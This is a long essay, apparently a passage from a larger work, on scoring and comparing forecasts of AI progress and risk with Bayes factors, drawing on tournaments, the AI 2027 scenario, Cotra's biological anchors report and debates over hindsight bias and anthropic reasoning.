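| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

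Todd blames two mistakes for his low numbers. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can barely move for years and then rise quickly. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

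Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic is a little generous. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, so at the slow end they were wrong by a factor of three. Revenue forecasts can also be too high, and Todd suspects that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 will turn out to be.

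People who already expected fast progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Half of the 421 respondents to a survey that Epoch AI analysed expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks and slightly high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% against an actual 80.9%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

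Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue. These results are fairly good by the standards of the field. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges on similar questions. For one question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen inside more than half of them.

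The AI Futures Project made unusually specific predictions in *AI 2027* and graded the ones for 2025 itself. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

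The grade depends heavily on how one groups the predictions, because seven of the 15 numerical ones concern computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within categories first gives the lower figure. The authors chose the lower figure because they were mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power would achieve, not how much companies would have. This seems right, and it is also a rough way to avoid counting one cause seven times.

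*AI 2027* described one future without giving probabilities for faster or slower versions, so the 65% pace isn't a log score and can't show by what factor the scenario beat a rival. Its authors instead use the figure to stretch the rest of the scenario. At 65% of the original pace, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This projection assumes the scenario has the right events in the right order, which its record for 2025 can't confirm.

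### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Most people who consult these records want to know whom to believe about the next few decades. The records can help with that only if forecasters who disagree about the long range also make different short-range forecasts. If two groups give a result the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1, and a hundred such results still give a combined factor of 1.

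When A and B give similar probabilities, each result provides little evidence for one over the other. If A correctly gives each of many independent events a 60% chance and B gives 40%, A gains an average of 0.117 bits of evidence over B per question, so it takes about nine questions to gain one bit. If A correctly says 52% and B says 50%, it takes nearly 900 questions.

The 2022 tournament was close to the second case. Experts gave a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2%. But when Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' median short-range forecasts were very similar. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right. He compared the situation to standing near the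 start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where both look the same.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. They offer the less flattering explanation that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, and may do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades. This could apply to either side, but it would make a cautious record on next year's questions weak evidence of how carefully someone thinks about 2100.

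Once the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether short-range accuracy correlated with beliefs about long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that accuracy doesn't carry over to long-range forecasts, because the accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and 38 questions on which people mostly agreed don't give a good ranking of them.

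The same problem arises with timelines. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. The average was −0.014 for the group with short timelines and +0.059 for the other, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. Progress was faster than the median forecast on some benchmarks and slower on others, so neither group gained much by being bolder or more cautious. Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters, despite the late dates in her 2020 report.

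Even a clear win on benchmark questions might not have settled much between Lifland and Erdil. They disagree about timelines largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing real work, so his forecast of the 2040s could still be right even if Lifland beat him on every benchmark question.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody knows how quickly that skill fades on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, so an excellent record on one type of question didn't carry over even to a closely related type.

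Some of the tournament's remaining questions may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.09.

### Moving towards people who have lately been right

These track records are a good reason to move some way towards the people who expected faster progress. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contest, in the 2022 tournament and in the forecasts that Todd scored. These misses are more informative than three made on the same day, because the forecasters had years to learn from the earlier results. Someone who sees that their 2021 forecast was too low and is too low again in 2025 has made a new mistake. The errors are also about AI itself,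 whereas superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, which usually changes slowly.

The case against is that anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good in a period of fast progress. All these contests took place during one boom, so the results don't show whether a forecaster understood why AI was speeding up or would predict fast progress for any technology, which would have been badly wrong for hydrogen. Forecasters who did well in the boom might be just as slow to notice if progress stalled. Checking who also predicted the disappointments, such as SWE-bench Verified in 2025, would help tell the two kinds of forecaster apart, but there have been few disappointments to check.

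How far to move should depend on the question. For next year's benchmark scores, an onlooker should clearly lean towards the forecasters who got the last few years right, or towards a simple extension of the trend. For transformative AI, the update needs the same discount as the Olympiad bet. If λ, the chance that the forecasts reflect the two worldviews, is again 25%, and the shared probability is 5.45%, halfway between the two groups' forecasts of the gold medal, the cautious factor of 3.7 for the experts shrinks to (0.25 × 8.6 + 0.75 × 5.45) / (0.25 × 2.3 + 0.75 × 5.45) = 1.3. That moves an onlooker from even odds to 57% for the experts.

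Someone making a decision may not need to choose between the groups. Karger suggests running the calculation with each group's numbers. If a policy makes sense at both a 2% and a 12% chance of catastrophe, it doesn't matter which group has the better record. If it makes sense only at 12%, the decision depends on a disagreement that the results so far can't resolve.

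## Errors in judging forecasts after the fact

A Bayes factor requires two probabilities assigned before the event, one under each timeline, and agreement about what happened. People who argue over AI timelines often have only a scenario, a remembered conversation or a loosely defined word like "AGI", so they guess the rest. The error from a wrong guess can easily be larger than the update the evidence justifies.

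### Scenarios and medians read as dates

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the early 2030s as his new date for AI that codes on its own, "as opposed to 2027".

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Each forecast had become two to four years later, but measuring from 2027, the old most likely year, gives a shift of almost four years for Kokotajlo and almost eight for Lifland. Some newspapers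 also mistook the default output of the project's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

Scenarios tend to run earlier than their authors' medians. One commenter compared this to planning a project. The listed steps add up to four months, but an experienced person says six, because something usually goes wrong and nobody knows in advance what. A scenario has to describe particular events, so it tends to leave out delays that nobody can name. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan (2026) that the AI 2027 team wrote a scenario because it knew of no good one that played events all the way through.

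Someone who thinks *AI 2027* gave a 90% chance of AGI in 2027 will count non-arrival against it by a factor of up to 10. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%, and the factor against him can't exceed 2. The same misreading would give him too much credit if AGI did arrive in 2027. Against a rival who had said 5%, a 90% forecast would gain a factor of 18, while a 40% forecast would gain a factor of 8.

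The life-insurance comparison in defence of Cotra's report corrects the same mistake about medians, but a forecaster can still be blamed, because the comparison replaces a single date with a set of probabilities that anyone can score.

Scenario writers can prevent some of these errors. Lifland conceded that the project hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Yudkowsky said in December 2025 that the title *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch, and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. A cumulative probability next to the title, such as "40% by the end of 2027", would have helped more than either title. Reporters should compare medians with medians.

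### Forecasts reconstructed from memory

When nobody wrote a forecast down, people rely on what they remember believing. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how accurate such memories are. In 1972 they asked students in Israel (119 of them, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence) to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and for 15 possible outcomes of his trip to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to repeat their answers or, if they had forgotten them, to give the probabilities they would have given before the trip. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

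About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Only 57% tended to make the opposite error of remembering a lower probability for something that hadn't happened, and that result could easily be due to chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line through the typical remembered probabilities for each kind of event. The table applies their two lines.

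| Probability the student gave | Typically remembered if the event happened | Typically remembered if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

Misremembered forecasts can make the evidence for one forecaster over another look stronger or weaker than it was. Suppose A gave an event 20%, B gave it 10%, and it happened. The Bayes factor in A's favour is 2. If A relies on memory and recalls giving 61%, while B has a written record, the factor grows to 61/10, or about 6. If both rely on memory and B recalls giving 58%, it shrinks to 61/58, or about 1.05.

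It isn't always a mistake to give an event a higher probability after it happens. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, a forecaster should somewhat raise their estimate of the share of blue balls in the urn, but the score should still use only the 50% they gave before the draw.

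In an earlier experiment, Fischhoff told people how something had turned out and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. They still answered more like people who knew, so trying to ignore the outcome isn't enough. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky gives the usual remedy of writing predictions down in advance.

### Forecasts inferred from conduct

Yudkowsky mostly hasn't written down probabilities for AI's arrival. He said in 2021 that he considered naming years harmful and feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. But he admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

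Some readers took that remark to mean that Yudkowsky's median was about 2040. Others inferred 2028 to 2030 from his bet with Caplan and his comment about kindergarten. One commenter argued from his tone that he must be confident AGI will arrive by 2037, because he treats the people who believed in 2050 as fools, which would be very unfair if it arrived later.

The factors depend heavily on the median attributed to Yudkowsky. With a median of 2030, the evidence would favor him by a factor of 6.5 if AI arrives by then, and Cotra's 2020 model by a factor of 1.8 if it doesn't. If his median was 2040, he might have given arrival by 2030 only a 20% chance, and the factors would be 2.6 and 1.15.

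Without inferring numbers from a critic's remarks, we would let a critic who never gives any attack every forecast that turns out badly and never lose credit. But whoever does the inferring also chooses which remarks to include, and a half-serious bet shouldn't count as much as a considered forecast. A reasonable compromise is to score only the weakest claim the person clearly made. If Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" means at least 50% by 2045, and the 2020 model gives about 35% by interpolation, then arrival by 2045 would favour him by a factor of at least 1.4. His wording doesn't support any more credit than that on dates, whatever one thinks of his criticism of Cotra's method.

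### Choosing what to count

Cotra looks like a poor forecaster when judged by her median timeline, but a good one when judged by her predictions of training costs. In 2020 she predicted that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they gave it. However, Cotra's own forecast for the end of 2020 may have been too high. She predicted $20 million, and GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, though unreleased models may have cost more.

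A critic can reach a dishonest verdict using only true statements, by leaving out some of the results. Suppose forecaster A gave each of ten independent events a 60% chance, forecaster B gave each 40%, and five happened. Each event that happened favors A by a factor of 1.5, and each that didn't favors B by the same factor, so the total factor is 1. A critic who mentions only the five events that happened will seem to have shown that A is better by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

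A critic's report of a win for A is evidence that A is the better forecaster only to the extent that the critic was more likely to find such a win if A is better than if B is. A critic who set out to praise A would probably have found one in either case, so the report is very weak evidence. The remedy is to choose the events by a rule that ignores the results, such as "every question on which both people gave a number before 2023". If it is too late for that, one can at least look for B's five best forecasts as well.

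People can also change the milestone after the fact. Cotra defined transformative AI precisely, as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Nobody can plausibly claim that it has arrived. The meaning of "AGI" is much easier to change. In the comments on Alexander's retrospective on the report, one reader argued that anyone from 10 or 20 years ago would obviously call today's language models AGI. Another agreed and said people had changed the word's meaning because they had expected something more exciting.

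Suppose A gave AGI by 2026 a 40% chance and B gave it 10%. If AGI arrived in the loose sense but not the strict one, the loose meaning favours A by a factor of 4 and the strict meaning favours B by a factor of 1.5. The choice of meaning therefore changes the result by a factor of 6, which is more than almost any single event in this debate should. An onlooker should use the definition that came with the forecast. If there wasn't one, they should estimate how likely each forecaster was to have meant each version, and accept a factor close to 1.

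### "Right, but early"

A forecaster whose date has passed can say that the prediction was right and only the timing was off. Political experts often say this. *Expert Political Judgment*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, lists three common excuses, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory: the timing was off, it nearly happened, or it was bad luck. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to check whether experts changed their minds enough when events proved them wrong.

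Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts were more willing to believe that history had nearly gone another way when this protected their forecasts. They would say "I was almost right" but resisted the idea that they had almost been wrong. The tendency was stronger in people who liked simple explanations and definite answers. Tetlock also noted that a willingness to consider near misses can be seen as either open-mindedness or a refusal to concede.

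For timelines, the defence is legitimate to the extent that the forecaster gave later dates meaningful probability at the time. Suppose three people forecast when AGI will arrive, and it arrives in 2029.

| | By the end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a long tail | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B, confident | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| C, sceptical | 5% | 10% | 85% |

What happened favors A over C by a factor of 25/10 = 2.5, and C over B by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5. Yet A and B could both have written a scenario set in 2027, and could both now say they were right but early. B does worse than C because B had almost ruled out what happened, even though B's dates were closer than most of C's.

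Kokotajlo could fairly defend his forecast if AI as good as top experts arrives in 2031, since earlier in 2026 he gave a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next presidential term. Amodei would have a harder time. If "almost certainly no later than 2030" means 95%, he left 5% for everything after 2030. A rival who gave 15% to the years from 2031 to 2035 would have assigned at least three times as much probability as Amodei to AI arriving in that period.

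An observer may still decide that Amodei's words were stronger than his beliefs. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that experts who were 90% confident were right about 70% of the time. Reading such an expert's 90% as 70% cuts the largest penalty for a miss from 10 to 3.3. But the observer should apply that correction to everyone, and before the result is known. Otherwise, overconfident people get a reduced penalty when they are wrong while keeping full credit for being right.

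### Counting the same evidence twice

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he had once changed each input in the spreadsheet behind Cotra's report to a value he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he thought using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

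If Kokotajlo's impressions of AI progress set a model's inputs, the output reflects those impressions, and he shouldn't become more confident because the two agree. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance and then sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 should raise their probability to 40%. If they then put the same evidence into a model, treat the model's early date as independent support and apply the factor again, they will reach 57%.

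Something similar can happen to a whole field. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox took Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, put in growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since 2020, and got AGI in 2030. Alexander adds, correctly, that this matches the current mood. But that mood comes largely from watching the same five years of fast progress, so the match is weak evidence for either the mood or the model.

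The philosopher Clark Glymour described a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But if someone is already certain of the evidence, its probability is 1 under every theory, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the evidence can't support any of them.

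One common answer is to ask what probability each theory would have given the evidence if nobody had known about it. Another is that physicists did learn something new in 1915, that Einstein's theory implied the shift. Both answers help with timelines. Cotra wrote that her 2022 revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and much less from events. That was legitimate, because she was learning what older facts implied. It would be a mistake to revise a forecast to fit the facts of 2020 to 2022 and then praise the revised forecast for fitting them.

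To avoid crediting a revised forecast with the events that prompted the revision, a forecaster can keep a dated list of the evidence behind each revision and score the new forecast only on what happens afterwards. Someone comparing two theories of AI progress on older facts should ask what each theory's supporters would have predicted without knowing those facts. This takes some imagination, and hindsight bias makes it harder.

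### Blaming one wrong number

In a February 2026 retrospective, Alexander asks why a report with such good premises gave a date about 20 years too late. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model.

Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithmic progress made training about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, the annual gain was 200%, which is a threefold improvement. They expected effective compute, which also includes growth in computation, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the whole distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, so one can roughly estimate how far the error shifted their timeline by assuming steady growth.

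| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's data | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't work directly on a task that no model could yet do. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty and is faster on harder tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

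This explanation can't improve the 2020 forecast's score. The model gave a 5.23% chance of transformative AI by 2028, so its log score would be the log of 5.23% if transformative AI arrived by then. The explanation does matter for how much to trust the next forecast made in the same way, and Alexander's critics disagree with him about that.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the method was at fault. Rough estimates work when each guess is close. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of 2, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than 5. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the answer won't either. Over 90% of the computation in Cotra's estimate for animal evolution came from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that something had gone badly wrong. Alexander had already argued that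 the extreme estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible estimate barely changes the result. The essay compares this to an economist who gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and 10% to the arrival of rich aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, there would be reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

*Open Thread 422*, on Alexander's blog, reports a more specific objection from David Schneider-Joseph. To estimate how AI compared with the brain, Cotra used comparisons between artificial and natural things, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, though AI algorithms changed enormously over that time. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

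Another commenter suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer near 2050, and that if Cotra had used faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else. Alexander said that looking into it had made him believe this less, because there was really only one study to use, and even a generous reading of it would have given too late a date. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five reasons for shorter timelines, and faster algorithmic progress wasn't among them. She evidently had other inputs she could reasonably have changed.

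That reply weakens the one-parameter explanation even if nobody felt any pressure. In 2022 Cotra mainly blamed her idea of what a transformative model must do, along with the price of computation, while in 2026 Alexander mainly blamed algorithmic progress. When a model has several uncertain inputs, someone can nearly always find one that would have fixed the answer if changed, so finding one is weak evidence that the method was sound. Crox's calculation is better evidence because he replaced the growth rates with measurements and didn't pick them to get a date. But nobody has measured how much computation transformative AI needs, which is the hardest input and the one Yudkowsky most objected to. Until transformative AI arrives, Alexander can say only that most of the inputs people can check were good.

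Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values for such inputs. Giving algorithmic progress a range instead would have raised Cotra's probability for early dates and shown how much her forecast depended on that input. Anyone who corrects a failed model should also replace every input that can now be measured, even when that makes the answer worse.

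### When nobody would be left to update

Yudkowsky has bet on Manifold, at up to 40%, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. People can only read the result of that bet if he has lost, so every public record of such bets makes the pessimist look bad.

Some people conclude that survival isn't evidence for either forecast, because survivors are certain to find that they have survived, whether the risk was 1% or 40%. Given that someone is there to observe the result, both forecasts gave it a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor is 1. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made a related argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Disasters that would have prevented humans from existing can't appear in humanity's recent past, so the historical record makes them look rarer than they are.

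The best-known objection is a story from the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed the other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, a forecaster who in 2026 gives survival until 2030 a 60% chance learns something if they are still alive in 2030. Their survival favors a 99% forecast over their own by a factor of 0.99/0.60 = 1.65. The argument about ancient disasters is stronger, because nobody was there beforehand to give a probability.

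A defender could reply that the universe may be large enough to contain many civilisations like ours, and some would survive even if the risk was high, so the existence of survivors proves nothing. But a larger share would survive if the risk was low, which makes it less surprising to be one of them. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases, though the ordinary factor of 1.65 seems a sensible default when starting from a forecast made before the danger.

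For most timelines the dispute hardly matters, because people would live to see AI arrive even if it later killed them. In *AI 2027*, as Astral Codex Ten summarised it, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and could move against humans as early as 2030. Suppose A gave arrival by some date 40%, B gave it 5%, and both thought a tenth of arrivals would leave nobody alive by then. Non-arrival normally favours B by a factor of 0.95/0.60 = 1.58. Someone who fully accepts the selection argument should leave out the cases with no survivors:

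(0.95 / 0.995) / (0.60 / 0.96) = 1.53

The adjustment is large only when the forecast is about extinction itself or the forecaster expects AI to kill everyone almost as soon as it arrives. Otherwise it is tiny. Forecasters should therefore give separate probabilities for AI's arrival and for extinction.

### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

The argument that Yudkowsky started in December 2025 involved most of these problems. He wanted to check a criticism he had been making in private, that Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, especially its Oxford wing, had held bad views about AI and that those views had controlled the funding. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

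His examples were Cotra's report, whose median was 30 years away, and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that these represented the organisation's view and would affect his institute's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or a risk estimate above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not accept internal debates or party invitations as evidence.

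Yudkowsky also objected to a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance by 2036. He compared it to a scene on a sinking steamship, where one person shouts at the passengers to get to the lifeboats and a man in a much more expensive suit announces that his analysis does suggest a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The effect of the announcement is that passengers don't go to the lifeboats. This is a stronger argument than any complaint about the median, because it concerns what people do in response to an influential forecast.

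Other evidence also supported him. Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that would change its views, and by his account it gave all the prize money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into building AI. If that is accurate, insiders were more concerned than the public could tell.

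People who had known Open Philanthropy well gave a different account. One said that most of its AI safety funding went to scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's thresholds, partly because staff thought money could help most there. Others pointed out that it had acted on a real chance of AGI within 20 years when almost nobody else did. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model of AI takeoff said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, although Open Philanthropy published the model only after ChatGPT came out. Cotra had also publicly moved her median to 2040, then 18 years away, almost four months before ChatGPT.

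There is a written record of Oxford's timelines from 2017, when eight staff members of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre there, each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Cotra's 2020 model gave about 14% by 2034, while the middle of this group gave 50%. If AGI arrives by then, Oxford's score will differ by a factor of 3.6 depending on which document is taken to represent "Oxford". Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about Oxford's timelines. He has a better case on risk, since Toby Ord, one of the institute's best-known members, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%.

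The evidence about Open Philanthropy is weaker because much of it, on both sides, comes from memory. Staff who now know that AI progressed quickly may remember having been more worried than they were. Yudkowsky may remember their remarks as more representative than the staff intended. Suppose insiders would report a mixed set of views 90% of the time if mixed views had guided the funding, and 60% of the time if long timelines had controlled it. Their reports then favour the mixed account by a factor of only 1.5. Grant memos from before ChatGPT that justified large sums by short timelines might have a 60% chance of existing if the mixed account is true and a 5% chance if long timelines controlled the funding, so finding them would favour the mixed account by a factor of 12.

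Judging by the evidence people produced in the thread, Yudkowsky's claim that long timelines controlled the money seems too strong, while his claim about public promotion seems closer to the truth. Cotra's update was a personal forum post, and the two reports Yudkowsky named were much better known. Yudkowsky also argued that grants made "just in case" tended to pay for papers that did more harm than good. One person with inside knowledge called this a poor model of what staff thought. Better records of old probabilities wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because a funder can have reasonable timelines and still choose bad projects.

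## Checking whether forecasts move too much or too little

If a forecaster has published several dated probabilities for the same event, anyone can check, even before the outcome is known, whether the forecaster reacts too strongly or too weakly to news.

The check rests on the averaging rule that applied to Christiano's Olympiad forecast and to the crux form. Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It says that the average of what a forecaster expects to believe later must equal what they believe now. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, the derivation takes two lines:

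P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The first line splits H into the cases with and without E. The second rewrites each case using a conditional probability, so its right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each observation is.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described witch trials in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. Someone who would count both fast and slow AI progress in favour of short timelines makes the same mistake.

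The rule also settles whether a quiet year is evidence. Take the earlier onlooker, who trusts two forecasters equally when one gives arrival a 20% chance and the other 2%, and suppose the date is a year away. The onlooker's own probability of arrival is 11%. Since arrival would raise their trust in the bolder forecaster to 91%, non-arrival has to lower it to 45%:

0.11 × 91% + 0.89 × 45% = 50%

If the onlooker thinks one quiet year means nothing and plans to stay at 50% after it, the average is 54.5%. They would then expect to trust the bolder forecaster more next year than they do now, and would have no reason to wait until then to raise that trust.

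### Which drifts are coherent

The expected change in a forecaster's probability should be zero, but its direction can still be predictable, because a likely small move one way can balance an unlikely large move the other way. Yudkowsky has also written that a better forecaster's beliefs would wander at random, while other people's drift in predictable directions, which is wrong as a general rule.

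A forecaster might, at the end of 2026, give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, with a constant hazard. If it doesn't arrive, that probability should fall to 15.4% after one year, then 10.6%, 5.4% and finally zero. The forecaster can predict this decline with 80% confidence but shouldn't lower the forecast to zero now, because there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive and the probability will jump to 100%.

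The averaging rule doesn't apply to medians. For the constant-hazard forecaster who always says "ten years away", there is a 93% chance that next year's median date will be a year later than today's, and a 7% chance that AI will have arrived by then. The probability-weighted average of those two outcomes is about 10.3 years from today, compared with today's median of ten.

In 2023, after GPT-4 came out, Joe Carlsmith wrote that many people became more worried about AI each time a better model appeared, even if they had expected a model about that good. This kind of drift usually isn't coherent. Carlsmith noticed it in himself and thought it happened because future AI had seemed abstract until he saw it.

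His example used GPT-6, which was hypothetical then. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They will probably become more worried, but only by 8 points. If they say 10% today and jump to 50% when GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, they should have been more worried all along.

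People should sometimes expect to become more confident in something they think is unlikely. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and you think a tenth of such waterfalls would kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There will be a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. You will most likely pass no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position, and should expect to worry a little more as AGI gets closer.

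### How far a belief can expect to travel

The averaging rule also limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large change. If their probability is now p, they can give at most a p/q chance that it will ever reach a higher value q.

To see why, call that chance r. Suppose we look at the forecaster's belief when it first reaches q, or when the question resolves if it never does. The average belief at that point is at least r × q, because belief in the remaining cases can't be negative. That average must equal p, so r can't exceed p/q. Someone at 1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, and nobody can assign more than a 50% chance to their probability doubling. For a fall from p to a lower probability q, the limit is (1 − p)/(1 − q). Someone who is 90% sure of AGI by some date can assign at most a 20% chance to ever dropping to 50%.

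Carlsmith broke, or nearly broke, his own limit. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He had also given a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI agents by then, so his 5% implied a chance of only about 8% if they did. He expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant if he faced such machines, and he decided that the 5% had been wrong.

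In such cases, he advises admitting the mistake and moving to the better number. Holding a new estimate down to make it look consistent with a careless old one is a second mistake.

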